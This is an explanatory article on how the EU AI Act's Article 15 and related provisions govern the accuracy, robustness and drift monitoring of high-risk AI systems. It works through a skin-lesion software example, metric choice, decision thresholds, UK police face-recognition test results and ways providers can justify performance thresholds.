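# Accuracy requirements for high-risk AI: performance thresholds, stress testing and model drift

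## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Software that flags possibly cancerous lesions in photographs of skin is a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most systems almost free of obligations, and keeps its strictest product requirements for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under one of these requirements, the company that sells the skin-lesion software must make it accurate enough for its purpose and robust enough to cope with imperfect conditions, and the software must stay that way while in use.

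A dermatologist using software to detect melanoma would want to know what share of melanomas it catches and how many harmless moles it sends to biopsy. The Act sets no threshold for either, so the company has to choose the measures and thresholds itself and test the software against them. It also has to stress test the software on poor images and unfamiliar patients, and monitor it for drift, meaning changes in patients, cameras or clinical habits that can make an accurate system less accurate after release. What the company must be able to show depends on a few provisions, mainly Article 15.

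### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One depends on the existing product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the law covering that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside organisation. The skin-lesion software meets both conditions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it counts as a product in its own right because the company sells it separately and it has its own medical purpose. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts most software that informs a diagnosis in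 risk classes that require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to carry out such checks.

Whether an AI component counts as a safety component depends largely on what happens when it fails, and the draft guidelines count false negatives, false positives and drift as possible failures. In their example, a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, but a program that only schedules the heating is not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a similar rule to Article 6. Under that rule, software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

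A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, mentions exam scoring, CV-sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A system on this list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and a company that relies on it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

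The duties fall on providers and deployers. The provider, here the software company, develops the system or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or dermatology practice, uses the system under its own authority. Nearly all the duties on accuracy belong to the provider, who knows how the software performed in testing. The deployer needs the provider's instructions to judge whether those test results apply to its own patients and cameras, which it knows better than the provider does.

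A hospital that substantially modifies the software, for example by retraining it in a way not foreseen in the original assessment, becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25. Under the amended text, the original company must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

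The main duty is in paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, which requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

Recital 74 of the Act partly explains what "appropriate" means. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble. Courts use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duty by itself.) It ties the level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". For the skin-lesion software, purpose matters a good deal. A tool that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer must miss very few melanomas but can raise some false alarms, whereas a tool that helps a specialist decide what to cut out must raise fewer. The state of the art is harder to apply because it changes. A level that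 was respectable when the company designed the product may look poor five years later, and neither the article nor the recital makes clear whether an older product has to keep up.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with benchmarking and metrology (measurement science) authorities. It sets no deadline, and the Commission need only act "as appropriate". Recital 74 refers to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a related field. That law fixes maximum permissible errors for shop scales and gas meters, but the AI Act sets no comparable limits for software that looks for cancer.

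Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A metric is the rule that turns test results into a number, such as the share of real melanomas that the software flags. Stating only that a system is "95% accurate" would not be enough, because the provider must also say what the 95% measures.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. For example, a nurse may take a photograph out of focus, or the hospital's record system may attach the wrong age to it. On its face, this standard is stricter than "appropriate". The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions; the skin-lesion software might decline to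 score a blurred image and refer the patient to a doctor. The paragraph does not mention drift by name. A slow change in the patient population is not obviously an error or a fault, so the wording on consistent performance in paragraph 1 is probably a safer basis for a duty to withstand it.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operations. For example, software that flags suspicious skin lesions could be trained further on data skewed by its own errors. If doctors biopsy mainly the lesions it flags, most of the confirmed diagnoses available for training come from those lesions, and melanomas that it misses and doctors don't biopsy never enter the data as melanomas.

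Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

### Testing, declaring and documenting the level

The requirement to test a high-risk system comes from Article 9, on risk management, not Article 15. In the European Commission's July 2026 text of *Article 9*, paragraph 8 requires providers to test the system before it reaches the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

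"Prior defined" rules out a common form of cheating or self-deception, in which a company runs the test first and then picks a measure and pass mark that its product meets. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the phrase most naturally means a limit on how often the system may err. A classifier of skin lesions will always make some mistakes, so its provider can only promise that it catches at least a stated share of melanomas.

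Article 9(5) partly explains how a provider could arrive at that share. After the provider has taken measures to reduce risk, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". For the skin-lesion software, the obvious hazard is a missed melanoma. The remaining risk depends on how often the software misses one, how likely a doctor is to catch it anyway, and how the delay affects the patient. A provider that has worked through these factors has a reason for its threshold. However, the Act does not specify how acceptable risk relates to the threshold in paragraph 8, or who judges whether the risk is acceptable, though in the first instance that is the provider.

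Paragraph 6 also requires testing to ensure that systems perform consistently for their intended purpose, and paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions. Under the 2024 text, only Annex III systems could use the Act's scheme for such tests outside supervised "sandboxes". The July 2026 amendment extended the scheme to many Annex I products, including medical devices, but the separate rules on clinical studies still apply. Companies that already run a risk management process under other EU law, as medical device makers do, may include all of this in that process.

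Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the level of accuracy against which the provider tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. For software that analyses images of skin, overall accuracy can look excellent even if the software does badly on dark skin, when few of the test images showed dark skin.

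Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider prepares for authorities and notified bodies. It includes the metrics and why they suit the system, the main characteristics of the test data, dated and signed test reports, and the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups. This documentation provides the evidence and reasoning behind the declaration that Article 15 requires. Under the 2026 amendment, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, but these companies must still provide the elements that Annex IV lists.

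To report accuracy by group, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group, but EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin or health. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

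### Results in the law, methods in the standards

Article 15 specifies the results required but almost nothing about how to reach them. It sets no sample size, list of approved metrics or protocol for stress tests. As is usual in EU product law, legislators set the essential requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical methods in harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity. Most of these standards are still missing for the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

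Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters sort them. Most require organisations to run a process or produce a document rather than meet a performance target. Only a minority deal directly with risks specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data. The raters were AI engineers and researchers, and lawyers might have classified some requirements differently, but the broad result fits the text. A provider with no accuracy figure to meet has to show how it chose its own, and much of the paperwork exists for that purpose.

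### The dates, and what else changed in 2026

None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2024 text, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. In an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Union postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* places most AI-enabled medical devices in the August 2028 group, and the skin-lesion software belongs there too. Older papers give the original dates, as do some recent ones, including one that Schnitzer and colleagues presented after the amendment.

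Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. A system's place on the market is dated from the first sale of its type and model, so a company that launches its skin-lesion software in July 2028 may go on selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption conflicts with the concern about lasting performance, because it favors software whose design stays the same, which is especially likely to drift as patients and cameras change.

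The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU merely gave itself more time. That is fair for the wording on accuracy, since the amendment leaves Articles 9, 13 and 15 unchanged, but it did change which products those articles apply to.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be written into the sector's own legislation. The Commission must now add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028.

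In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the move on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and argue that the move leaves the status of such systems uncertain for two years. The timing seems to me the weaker part of their complaint.

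Under the new dates, no Annex I product has to meet the high-risk requirements before August 2028, so machinery will fall behind the others only if the Commission misses its deadline. Ståhl and Romani's doubt about content is more serious, because nobody yet knows how fully the new machinery rules will reproduce the duties on accuracy and robustness. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

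Duties may also be reduced for products that remain in Section A. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be relaxed where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. The accuracy requirement in Article 15 could be among them, but the overall level of protection may not fall.

Medical devices could still leave Section A. During the negotiations on the amendment, Parliament wanted to handle their AI requirements wholly within device law, but the Council's preference for parallel duties under both laws won, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. A separate proposal of December 2025 to simplify the device rules would move medical devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then bind device makers only where the Commission adopted further acts applying them, according to *EC proposes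 changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Parliament plans to vote on the proposal in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports. Unless it becomes law, the company with the skin-lesion software has to prepare for Article 15 to apply from August 2028.

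## What "accuracy" measures

The company with the skin-lesion software has to declare the software's accuracy, a word the AI Act uses more broadly than engineers do. Engineers usually mean the share of answers that a system gets right. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk systems and tells them to read accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task. The Commission calls the share of right answers "statistical accuracy" and warns against confusing the two. Statistical accuracy is one possible metric among several, and the standards are to require providers to select, declare and validate their metrics with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in mind.

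The warning matters most when a system looks for something rare, such as melanoma, because a useless system can then get nearly every answer right.

### Four outcomes and the metrics built on them

A system that answers yes or no can produce four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a real case that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a real case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a healthy person whom it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person whom it does not flag.

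Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. A program that always answers "no" is right about the 9,900 healthy people and wrong about the 100 ill ones, so its statistical accuracy is 99% even though it detects no cases. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 90 of the 100 ill people and clears 8,910 of the healthy ones, but it misses 10 cases and raises 990 false alarms. It gives 9,000 right answers, so its statistical accuracy is 90%, nine points lower than that of the program that always answers "no".

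| Metric | Formula | Always "no" | Working test | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99% | 90% | Which kind of error the system makes |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% | False alarms |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% | Missed cases |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 8.3% | Missed cases |
| F1-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.15 | Which error dominates, and all true negatives |

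Most people are surprised that a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of only 8.3%. Of the 1,080 people it flags, 990 are healthy, or eleven in twelve. Because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, a 10% error rate among them produces far more false positives than true positives. Precision would be higher in a population where the disease was more common.

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. A system with 90% precision and 50% sensitivity gets the same score, 0.64, as one with 50% precision and 90% sensitivity, although a cancer clinic is unlikely to consider them equally good. A more general version, Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity), gives sensitivity more weight as β rises above 1.

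Two more metrics apply to systems that output a score. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC summarises performance across every cut-off, so it doesn't show how the system performs at the one a clinic uses. It also doesn't account for how rare the disease is, so a system with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise eleven false alarms for each case it finds.

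A system is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives a probability p, a share p have the disease, or P(disease | score = p) = p. A calibrated system may still be unable to distinguish people with the disease from those without it. In the example, a program that gave all 10,000 people a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify who has the disease. AUROC measures how well the scores rank people, but not whether they are calibrated. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but would make a calibrated system report half the true risk.

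### The app with "99.8% accuracy"

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a skin cancer app claimed to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". If one user in 500 has a melanoma, a program that always answers "no" is also 99.8% accurate, even though it detects none.

The news headline they cite makes the narrower claim of 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer". This most naturally means the share of the app's all-clears that are correct, or TN / (TN + FN), known as negative predictive value. The working test in the example scores even higher on this measure. It gives 8,920 people the all-clear and is right about 8,910 of them, or 99.9%, but it misses one ill person in ten. The app may be excellent, but under either reading the figure doesn't show what share of melanomas it catches or how many harmless moles it flags.

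### Decision thresholds and acceptance thresholds

The skin-lesion software probably gives each photograph a score and flags those above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also sends more harmless moles to biopsy. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe the system at one threshold, and the hospital needs the provider to declare that threshold along with them.

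An acceptance threshold is the level of a metric, such as 95% sensitivity, that the system must reach before the provider may release it or keep it in use. It applies to the product's test results, whereas the decision threshold applies to each patient. The right acceptance threshold depends on the risk. A limit on only one kind of error is easy to meet. For example, software that flags every photograph has a sensitivity of 100%.

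The decision threshold can follow from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a lesion is a melanoma, C_FN the cost of missing one and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the lesion has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, that is, when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

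If missing a melanoma is as bad as 49 unnecessary biopsies, the software should flag every lesion with a probability of at least 1/50, or 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which also maximises expected statistical accuracy. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. At the 2% threshold, software that reports 1% for lesions whose real risk is 4% would flag none of them.

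The same reasoning applies to the choice between the working test and the program that always answers "no". The working test avoids 90 missed cases but produces 990 false alarms, so it is better whenever one missed case is worse than eleven false alarms.

### Police face recognition at different settings

Tests of British police systems show how much accuracy depends on the decision threshold. In live face recognition, software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity score passes a threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports how the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, evaluated the software used by two forces. Volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The laboratory then ran the footage against a watchlist that included the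 volunteers to count hits, and against one that did not include them to count false alerts.

At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, Mansfield expected about one false alert for every 6,000 people not on it. Lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56, with face-detection settings held constant, raised the hit rate from 79% to 94%. It also raised false alerts from none to 1.15% of passes, measured against a test watchlist of 178,000 faces.

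At the lower setting of 0.56, false matches were also uneven across groups. The software wrongly matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white volunteers, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. At 0.60 Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and recommended staying at that level or above. But only seven people had a false alert at 0.60, none of them white, which is too few to show that the groups fare equally.

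The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a different use, in which police search the custody images in the Police National Database for a match to a suspect's photograph. The laboratory ran about 3,500 searches for people who were in a test database of 180,000 images and about 3,900 for people who were not.

| Decision threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
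|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The hit rate is nearly the same at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, but the false-positive rate differs twelvefold. The highest threshold, 0.90, removes the false positives, but the groups remain unequal because their hit rates now differ. At that threshold the algorithm found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black subjects, and these differences were statistically significant.

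The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these results reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns a match in over 99% of searches when the person is in the database. It gives no false-positive rate and says only that the algorithm wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's tests, hit rates of 99% occurred only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the gap between Black and white women is wide. The Home Office also notes that trained staff check every potential match before anyone acts on it, but the laboratory did not test this safeguard.

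The police had already tried a stricter setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That share includes both correct and incorrect matches, so it doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only eight points, but most of those photographs were clear, and the hit rate might fall far more on stills from security cameras.

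A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that a replacement algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the department says more carefully that police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old algorithm also had no significant variation between groups in false positives at settings of 0.85 and above.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compares results at a decision threshold with something close to an acceptance threshold. College of Policing guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than one person in 1,000 in most live operations. At a decision threshold of 50 (this software uses a different scale) with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the expected rate is one in 1,900, which is within that limit. The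 rate for Black women is about one in 375, which exceeds it, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable at that setting. With 1,800 faces on the watchlist, the same software at the same threshold passes for every group, because fewer faces mean fewer chances of a false match. The estimate for Black women is rough, since all the false alerts at this setting came from ten volunteers.

A system that makes few errors can still bring very little benefit. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. The specificity was almost perfect, but from these numbers alone the system is hard to tell apart from the program that always answers "no", because nobody can calculate its sensitivity without knowing how many people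 on the watchlist walked past.

### How far the choice of metric is a value judgement

The police cannot determine by measurement whether extra leads are worth extra false matches of Black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that every evaluation of accuracy involves choices of this kind, which they call "techno-normative" because each is both a technical step and a judgement about which harms matter.

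Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing a single metric means taking a position on the harm of each error. Statistical accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as equally bad, and precision ignores missed melanomas altogether. Combining metrics requires a further judgement about how to weight them. In an Fβ-score, the effect of β is not linear, and an outsider would struggle to work out from the final number what priority the developer gave to each error. They favour reporting the metrics separately because this makes the result easier to inspect, but the developer must still decide how strict to be on each one.

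Choosing test data also requires judgement, because a developer has to decide which groups the data must represent well enough to measure. In the Police National Database results, for example, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women. Only a breakdown by both ethnicity and gender shows that the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

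The argument applies to the choice of metric, not to the results. Once a provider has fixed the metric, the decision threshold and the test data, someone else can check whether the score is correct. Some choices are also bad under almost any set of values. For example, someone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than eleven false alarms cannot defend a metric that ranks the always-"no" program above the working test.

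One could make the ratio of C_FN to C_FP the only value judgement and treat everything after it as engineering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that even this ratio assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists deny. The ethical objection is serious, but a clinic's decisions imply a ratio whether or not it states one. A clinic that flags lesions at a calibrated probability of 2% acts as though a missed melanoma were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and stating that number at least lets doctors and patients dispute it.

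The Commission's request allows the standards to name metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified", which could narrow the choice of metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave the hard judgements to providers.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Even a well-chosen metric is an average over many people. Two models can each be right about 80% of job applicants but wrong about different ones, so one model may reject an applicant the other would accept. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It can happen without any mistake by the developer, because training involves many arbitrary choices, such as the sample of data and the random starting point. When perfect accuracy isn't possible, different choices can produce errors about different people.

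Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose to measure the disagreement and pass the result on to deployers. They start from the most accurate model available and collect others whose statistical accuracy is no more than a margin ε below it. This collection is called the Rashomon set. For each person x, they count the models that predict 1 and the models that predict 0, and define

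conflict ratio(x) = smaller of the two counts / number of models in the set.

If 60 of 100 models select an applicant for interview and 40 do not, the applicant's conflict ratio is 0.4. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in a dataset whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ.

Finding every model in the set is usually impossible, so Frohnapfel and colleagues train a few hundred with different settings and on different resamples of the data. They checked this shortcut on artificial data in which half the cases had random 50/50 outcomes. Models trained on identical data agreed far too much, while 200 models trained on resampled data came close to the right answer. The researchers also checked it on a reoffending dataset, for which an existing algorithm can list every simple decision tree in the set,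 more than two million in total. At least one of those trees disagreed with the others for 52% of the people in the data. In a sample of 500 models, the figure was 48%.

Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on Article 13 and Annex IV, which mention accuracy for "specific persons". A provider cannot know whom a hospital or employer will assess, so they suggest that the provider supply a tool for computing the conflict ratio of each new case. Deployers would then send high-conflict cases to a human instead of relying on the system. The researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act now requires of deployers.

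The legal basis is weak. Annex IV refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", and Article 13 requires such information only "when appropriate", so a provider could reasonably respond with results by age, sex and skin type. Neither text mentions alternative models.

The measure also depends heavily on ε. In the main experiment, on employment data, the best model was 77.6% accurate and ε was 0.1, so the set could include models that were only 67.6% accurate. A rejected applicant may fairly complain if an equally accurate model would have accepted her, but her complaint is weaker if that model is ten percentage points less accurate. Further experiments with other types of model used an ε of 0.02.

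Rare conditions cause a worse problem. In the example of 10,000 people, the always-"no" program and the working test differ by nine points of statistical accuracy, so with ε at 0.1 both could belong to the same set. They would disagree about all 1,080 people the test flags, mainly because the always-"no" program can't detect the condition. Frohnapfel and colleagues balanced their more lopsided datasets before the experiments and note that other metrics can define the set, which would be necessary for melanoma software.

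Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If the training photographs show few melanomas on dark skin, every model in the set may miss the same ones, and the conflict ratio will be zero. Frohnapfel and colleagues advise caution about a ratio of zero, because a small set may not include a model that would have disagreed.

A calibrated probability near the decision threshold already marks a case as doubtful, so a provider might also ask why it should train hundreds of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues reply that their method works with any kind of model and that calibrated models can contradict one another too. Their main experiments measure how well a small set of models detects disagreement. They do not show whether high conflict identifies wrong predictions better than the probability does.

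## How a provider sets and justifies a performance threshold

The company with the skin-lesion software knows which metrics it could report but has no pass mark. Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to set one before testing. The company needs an argument about patients, doctors and harm to explain to a notified body why the software needs a sensitivity of 85% rather than 80% or 95%. It then needs a test large enough to show that the software reaches that sensitivity.

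### From intended purpose to metric

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the intended purpose first in the technical documentation, and the reasoning behind a threshold has to start there too. If the company writes that the software helps family doctors decide which adults with a suspicious mole to refer to a dermatologist, it is clear who the patients are, who takes the photographs and what should happen after an alert. A description such as "analyses photographs of skin" is too vague to support any threshold.

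The company next lists the harms that could follow. The worst is that a patient with melanoma gets an all-clear and comes back a year later with a tumour that has spread. Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the list should include a busy doctor who meant to refer a patient but doesn't because the software flagged nothing. Both harms come from false negatives, which sensitivity measures. False positives lead to needless appointments and biopsies and a longer queue for everyone else, so the company also needs to set a level for specificity.

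The provider also has to decide what counts as one case. A patient may have five moles photographed, one of them a melanoma. If the software misses the melanoma but flags a harmless mole beside it, the patient still sees a dermatologist, who will probably find the cancer. The software has succeeded if the provider counts by patient, but failed if it counts by mole. Counting by patient better reflects the harm in referral decisions, but software that tells a specialist which moles to remove needs to be assessed by mole.

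For some systems, the right metric is clear but nobody can measure it. The obvious harm from CV-sorting software is that it rejects suitable applicants, so the provider would want to know what share of them it rejects. But employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job. If the provider uses past hiring decisions as labels, it measures agreement with past recruiters, including their prejudices, and setting a high threshold on that metric may increase the share of suitable applicants the software rejects.

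Once a provider has chosen a metric, it can justify a threshold in four main ways. It can compare the software with the people or procedure being replaced, weigh benefits against costs, set a limit on harm, or point to what comparable products achieve.

### Parity with the doctor

The argument from parity is that society already accepts the errors of existing practice, so software that makes no more of them leaves nobody worse off. This is the easiest argument to explain to patients, but it depends on which doctors the provider chooses for comparison. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies of how well ophthalmologists detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Measured against expert grading of photographs, the ophthalmologists' average sensitivity was 33%, 34% and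 73% in three studies, so parity with the first group would allow software that misses two in three patients with the disease.

The existing procedure may also be no examination at all. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. Almost any software finds more disease than no examination, so this comparison would justify a very low threshold. The comparison is a fair argument for offering the software to people who would otherwise go unexamined, but not for replacing a working clinic with it.

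Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else depends on a family doctor noticing a problem. They argue that software that replaced the yearly checks would have to outperform dermatologists, but software that only supported family doctors could be less accurate.

When software assists doctors, the relevant comparison is between their performance with it and without it. Suppose that a doctor and the software would each find 80 of 100 melanomas alone, and that the doctor refers every patient either one flags. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 96. If they miss the same 20, the software adds only false alarms. A doctor who stops looking carefully because the software is there may do worse than without it. The software's sensitivity is 80% in all these cases, so the provider has to test how well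 doctors perform with it.

Even when software misses the same share of melanomas as doctors do, its errors can be harder to catch. Different doctors miss different melanomas, so a second opinion can catch some of them. Software that fails on a certain kind of lesion fails on it in every clinic that uses the product, and running the software again does not help. A provider that relies on parity with doctors therefore has to compare the kinds of cases missed as well as their number.

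### Weighing benefits against costs

A provider can also choose the level at which the software does more good than harm. The ratio of error costs that sets a decision threshold can serve here too. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 49 false alarms, then

net benefit = melanomas found − false alarms / 49,

where the result is in melanomas found. Suppose that 10,000 patients visit their doctors with suspicious moles and 100 have melanoma.

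| Option | Melanomas found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors alone (80% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 80 | 1,980 | 39.6 |
| Software at a low decision threshold (90%, 70%) | 90 | 2,970 | 29.4 |
| Software at a higher decision threshold (85%, 80%) | 85 | 1,980 | 44.6 |
| Refer everyone | 100 | 9,900 | −102.0 |

At the low decision threshold, the software finds ten more melanomas than the doctors but has a lower net benefit, because its 990 extra false alarms are as bad as 20 missed melanomas. The calculation also links the two acceptance thresholds, since software with 85% sensitivity has a higher net benefit than the doctors only if it raises fewer than about 2,225 false alarms, which requires a specificity of at least 77.5%.

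Any such ratio is open to ethical objection. Even if a provider accepts one, the net benefit depends on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 10,000 patients have melanoma, the software at its low threshold has a net benefit of about −16, so referring nobody would be better. Net benefit also does not reflect which patients the errors affect. At the higher threshold it is still 44.6 even if the 15 missed melanomas include all those on dark skin. A provider who argues from net benefit therefore needs separate minimum levels for groups of patients.

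### A budget for harm

Instead of adding up good and harm, the provider can decide how much harm is tolerable and work backwards. The share of all patients who suffer serious harm because of a miss is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × share of misses the doctor does not catch × share of delays that cause serious harm.

Suppose the company and its medical advisers will tolerate serious harm from a delayed melanoma diagnosis in at most one patient in 10,000. Suppose also that 1% of patients have melanoma, doctors catch two-thirds of the melanomas the software misses, and a fifth of delayed diagnoses cause serious harm. Then 0.01 × (1 − sensitivity) × 1/3 × 1/5 must not exceed 0.0001, so the software may miss at most 15% of melanomas, which requires a sensitivity of at least 85%.

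This approach is close to the wording of Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It also makes the assumptions visible and shows how much the threshold depends on them. If doctors trust the software and catch only one-third of its misses, the required sensitivity rises to 92.5%. Few companies will know before release what share of misses doctors will catch, so a cautious company would assume a low one.

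The budget itself is harder to defend. Someone has to decide that harm to one patient in 10,000 is tolerable, and the patients who bear the risk rarely take part in that decision. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, says that defining the acceptable residual risk is a key task in the planned European standard on AI risk management. The approach works worst for fundamental rights, because a company can hardly propose a tolerable rate of unlawful discrimination in hiring as it might for delayed diagnoses.

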